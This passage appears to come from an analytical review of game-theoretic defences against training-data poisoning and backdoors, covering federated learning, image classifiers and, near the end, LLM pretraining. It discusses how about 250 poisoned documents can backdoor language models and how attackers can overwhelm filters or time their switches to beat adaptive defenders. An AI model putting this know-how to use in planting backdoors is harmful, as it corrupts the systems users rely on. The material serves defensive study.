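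None of the baselines was an equilibrium filter of the kind that Ou and Samavi compute. Against one of the fixed cut-offs, the attacker always put his poison one percentile inside it, but against the Elastic rule he followed a similar rule of his own and retreated when the defender tightened her cut-off. With k = 0.5 and a reference of 90, the cut-off settles at about 87.3 and the poison at about 85.7. The attacker could do more harm by staying just under the cut-off, which would then settle near 89. Some of the Elastic rule's advantage may therefore come from an attacker who retreats too far.

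The paper also tests attackers who depart from its equilibrium strategy. They put poison at the 99th percentile with probability p and at the 90th otherwise. The paper treats p = 1 as rational and p = 0 as greedy and short-sighted, and concludes that the rational attacker gains more. However, the greedy attacker's poison made up 22.7% of the remaining data under both rules, while the rational attacker's made up 18.2% under Tit-for-tat and 14.4% under Elastic. These percentages do not measure the harm the poison did, so they do not show which attacker gained more.

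In the same test, Tit-for-tat switched to strict trimming when the share of poison in a round exceeded 1 − p + 0.05. For the greedy attacker this threshold is 105%, which no share can exceed, so the collector could never punish him. She punished the rational attacker after 13 rounds on average. The trigger also uses the attacker's true p, which describes the behaviour a real defender would have to learn.

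### Reasoning a few levels deep

*Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can slightly alter every image in each small batch of training data. The defender then alters the batch herself, within a similar limit, and trains the model on the result. She also has a set of clean images. The attacker wants to raise the model's loss on clean images and the defender wants to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. It is too large to solve over a whole training run, so both sides plan one training step at a time.

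As in Butler and colleagues' model, each player reasons to a limited depth. Here a level-0 player does nothing, and a level-k player best-responds to an opponent at level k − 1. Chen and colleagues link the levels to computing power by allowing a level-1 player to use only first derivatives, a level-2 player second derivatives as well, and so on. At level 1, the attack and the defence are

x′ = x + ε·g(x) and x″ = x′ − ε·g(x′)

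where x is the original image and ε limits the size of the change. The direction g is the one in which a small change to the image would most increase the loss on clean images after the next training step. He moves the image in that direction, and she moves it in the opposite one.

The defender's formula contains nothing about the attacker. She acts after he does, so her best correction depends only on the altered images she has received. Only the attacker has to predict his opponent. A higher level therefore makes the defender's calculation more accurate without giving her a better model of the attacker, and she keeps no record of attacks.

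The only comparison with an equilibrium strategy is in a small artificial regression problem, where every strategy from level 2 upwards is a Nash strategy. The Nash defender's loss was 0.0108 against a level-0 attacker (who does nothing), 0.0121 against level 1 and 0.0123 against level 2. The simpler level-1 defender's loss was slightly higher each time, at 0.0109, 0.0123 and 0.0124.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

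| Attacker's level | Defender at level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| 1 | 17.1% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 51.1% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 12.8% | 48.6% | 52.1% | 55.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the first level. Averaged over all attackers, moving from level 0 to level 1 raised accuracy by 28 points, while moving from level 3 to level 4 raised it by little more than one point. Computing time rose sharply with each level. The level-1 defence also worked against attacks from outside the framework. For example, it raised accuracy from 23.1% to 67.3% against an attack that evolves patterns of altered pixels by trial and error.

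The level-1 defence does not require knowledge of the attacker's goal. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker tried to make the model give a chosen label to images of other things. The attack succeeded 78% of the time with no defence and 16% of the time against the level-1 defence, although that defence was designed only to protect overall accuracy.

The defender had 5,000 clean images, and a model trained only on these and some standard variations of them reached 51.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. No poisoner could affect that figure, so it is the closest thing here to a maximin guarantee. The basic level-1 defence reached only 48.6% against a level-4 attacker. When the defender trained on both the corrected data and the clean images, with the same variations, she reached 56.7% against a level-1 attacker and 54.5% against a level-4 one. The poisoned data, once corrected, therefore added about three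 to five points. A defender with enough clean data can discard the rest, so an adaptive defence is useful only if it does better than that.

### Training against simulated attackers first

In federated learning, the defender who runs the central server may not know which kind of attack to expect. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *uncertain* attacks, which the defender has prepared for but does not know are present, from *unknown* attacks, which she has not prepared for.

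The standard equilibrium defence is a Bayesian Stackelberg strategy. The defender lists the possible types of attacker, gives each a probability, and commits to the policy with the best average result when every type responds optimally. Pan and colleagues point out that this policy stays fixed during training, so the defender does not adapt to what the attacker's updates reveal about his type.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, respond to uncertainty about the attacker with a guarantee that covers all of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, instead look for a policy that is easy to adapt. Their defender chooses starting parameters θ to maximise

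the average over attack types ξ of J(θ + ηg, φ_ξ, ξ)

J is the defender's total payoff, g is the direction of improvement she estimates after watching an attacker of type ξ for a while, and η is the size of the adjustment. The attacker's strategy φ_ξ is his best response to the adjusted policy. Without the term ηg, this would be the Bayesian Stackelberg problem.

Before real training begins, the defender runs the following steps about 100 times in a simulation:

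1. She draws ten attacks from her list.
2. For each one, she plays the current policy and adjusts it to what she sees.
3. The simulated attacker trains against the adjusted policy.
4. She works out how to improve each adjusted policy further, and moves the starting policy in the average of those directions.

A simpler version, which Li and colleagues call meta-RL, leaves out the third step and uses attackers with fixed methods. In both versions, the policy sets three numbers in each round: how far to shrink large updates, how many extreme values to trim, and how strongly to clean the finished model.

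The simulation needs data, but the server cannot see the devices' data, so it starts with 100 trusted MNIST digits or 200 CIFAR-10 photographs and trains a generator on them to produce many more. Once real training begins, the defender adjusts her policy to the actual attacker over 50 rounds for MNIST or 100 for CIFAR-10. She cannot measure her true payoff during this time, so she estimates it from the generated data.

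### How well the adapted defence did

The table gives results for meta-RL on CIFAR-10. The first number is the model's average accuracy and the second is how often a backdoor worked, both in per cent. IPM and LMP attacks are meant to ruin the whole model, while BFL and DBA attacks plant backdoors. FLTrust uses trusted data to assess updates, and NeuroClip limits the signals inside the trained network.

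| Attack | No defence | FLTrust | FLTrust + NeuroClip | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| IPM | 13.7 / 3.1 | 68.3 / 10.5 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| LMP | 11.2 / 11.7 | 70.7 / 9.9 | 70.8 / 10.4 | 71.1 / 3.7 |
| BFL | 71.4 / 100 | 71.5 / 100 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| DBA | 70.1 / 78.2 | 70.1 / 80.5 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
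| IPM + BFL | 31.0 / 82.2 | 69.1 / 100 | 68.2 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 0.3 |
| LMP + DBA | 11.2 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 76.2 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

Meta-RL was much better than FLTrust at stopping backdoors, but no better at preserving accuracy. Its clearest advantage was against DBA, which splits a backdoor pattern among several devices. The published results for the combined defence are identical to four decimal places under BFL and with no attack, so one of them may be a copying error. The researchers fixed the random seeds and do not report how much the results varied between runs.

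All four basic attacks were in the pre-training set, and the last two rows only combine them. The table therefore shows how well the defender recognises and handles attacks she has already trained against. It doesn't compare meta-RL with a Bayesian Stackelberg policy, because every baseline is a fixed, hand-designed defence.

Li and colleagues tested the pre-trained policy without adaptation, and under IPM it reached 61% on the digits and 13% on CIFAR-10. Adaptation from a random starting policy reached 41% and 38%, and pre-training followed by adaptation reached about 90% and 69%. The method clearly needs both stages. But the unadapted policy is a poor stand-in for an equilibrium defence, because it was trained to be adapted, whereas a Bayesian Stackelberg policy is designed to be played unchanged.

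Accuracy also depended on the trusted data. On the digits under IPM, it fell from 89.5% with 100 trusted images to 85.5% with 60 and 69.0% with 20. The set of 20 contained no examples of two of the ten digits.

### Attacks missing from the rehearsal

Li and colleagues prove that the gap between the adapted policy's payoff against a new attack and its average payoff in pre-training depends on how much the new attack's effects differ from those seen in pre-training. The guarantee is useful when the effects are similar but provides almost no information when they are completely different.

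Most of the new attacks tested are close to the rehearsed ones. After pre-training against an attacker that learns to control three settings, the full method reached 86.5% on the digits against that attacker, 87.2% against a version that controls only one setting, and 86.9% against an adaptive form of LMP. The one-setting attacker is a restricted version of the rehearsed one, so it should be easier to resist, although the paper presents the better results on unseen attacks as a surprise.

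Backdoors were harder to defend against when the defender didn't know the trigger. She prepared with artificial triggers designed to be as damaging as possible, but the attacker's real trigger still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. She did better when she tried to reconstruct the trigger from the model during training. When she knew the trigger but not the label the attacker wanted, the defence was unstable because it sometimes protected the wrong label.

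The full method provably finds an approximate equilibrium with error ε in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε². The number of samples per step grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many samples in total. The equilibrium is only local, meaning that neither player can improve much by making a small change. The proof assumes that the two sides' interests are strictly opposed. That assumption fits an attacker who wants to ruin the model, but someone planting a backdoor usually wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs so that people keep using it.

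The learning attackers in these tests had trained against the defender's starting policy before the real run began. Their moves depend on the current state of the model, but the paper describes no further training after that point, so the defender adapts to an attacker whose strategy is fixed. An attacker who knew about the adaptation phase could imitate one type for 100 rounds and then switch to another, much as Gan and colleagues' attacker feigns a set of payoffs.

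### A guarantee against any adaptive poisoner

Bose and colleagues avoid this problem by not estimating the attacker's strategy. Their model learns from one example at a time, and each example is poisoned with a fixed probability. The attacker can choose the poisoned examples after seeing everything the model has done so far, but must pick them from an allowed set, such as examples within a certain distance of the centre.

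The guarantee limits the average harm over a long run. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm when the model's parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after the next example. The defender picks any function λ and finds the largest possible value of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all parameters and all allowed poison. The average harm cannot exceed this value. To see why, add the expression up over many rounds. Each λ(θ′) cancels the λ(θ) of the following round, so only the first and last remain. If λ is bounded, these make almost no difference to the average.

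For example, suppose a program estimates an average by moving a fraction η of the way towards each new value. The true average is 0, one value in twenty is poisoned, and a poisoned value can be at most 10. Let the harm be the estimate, since any value above 0 is an error. With λ(θ) = θ/η, everything in the expression cancels except the expected new value, which is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. No attacker can keep the estimate above 0.5 on average, whatever the timing of the poison, and an attacker who always sends 10 reaches that limit.

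The defender can use the guarantee to choose how fast the model learns and how strongly to restrain its parameters, balancing low loss on clean data against a low limit on the worst-case harm from poisoning. Since she doesn't have the real data in advance, she tunes these settings on related tasks. Bose and colleagues used pairs of digits such as 4 and 9 to choose settings for telling 1 from 7. They then attacked the classifier in three ways, poisoning 1–5% of the data, and the harm always stayed below the guaranteed limit.

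A second proposed defence, for estimating averages, adds random noise to each update and reportedly reduced error greatly under attack. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's model, in which updates are linear and harm is squared error. If the attacker sent the same poison with or without the noise, the noise would only add its own variance to the error.

The main guarantee resembles maximin, because it holds for every attacker and does not improve when an attacker makes mistakes. It covers only simple models, such as linear classifiers, and requires the defender to know how often examples are poisoned. The tests compare safer settings with riskier ones and include no defence that learns the attacker's habits.

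### When a few hundred documents are enough

People who rate a chatbot's answers may be trying to corrupt it. Bose and colleagues apply their guarantee to a simple program that learns from human ratings to score answers for helpfulness and correctness. Companies use such scores to train language models and collect ratings continually, so a defender could watch for suspicious patterns and react.

The defender has far less to learn from when the poison is in a language model's pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models learned from much more clean text, but this did not protect them.

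Suppose the training set has 100 million documents and 250 are poisoned, or one in 400,000. If the defender reads 10,000 at random, she has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one poisoned document. She would have to read four million to expect to find ten. From those ten, she could estimate the share of the poison that used a certain phrase, with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

If a detector found all 250, the defender would have plenty of data on the attacker's methods. But she could also delete them, so what she learned would help her only if he attacked again in the same way. A less reliable detector would give her a biased record, as rangers' searches for snares do.

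A backdoor also changes the model's behaviour little until someone uses the trigger, so the collector's quality score in *Interactive Trimming* and the loss on clean images in Chen's study may look normal. Filtering at random rates does little to stop the attacker either. If a filter removes 90% of his documents, he can insert 2,500 and still expect 250 to get through.

### How long the attacker must stand still

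Even with visible poison and trusted data, the defender has to learn faster than the attacker changes. The two-filter game, in which the equilibrium mix loses 6 points of accuracy on average, shows how much faster. Suppose he switches between all-far and all-near poison every m rounds, and she takes d rounds to notice each switch. Until she notices, she is using the wrong filter and loses 12 or 7. Afterwards she loses 3 or 4. Her average loss is

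3.5 + 6d/m

which is below 6 only if d is less than 5/12 of m. If she needed 100 rounds to adapt, as the defender in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests did, he would have to keep to one kind of poison for more than 240 rounds before learning paid off.

An attacker who knows how long the defender takes to adapt can switch as soon as she has caught up. She then always has the wrong filter and loses 9.5 on average, far more than if she had never tried to learn. A hedged response or a no-regret rule would limit this loss, but none of the trimming rules or meta-learned policies includes either.
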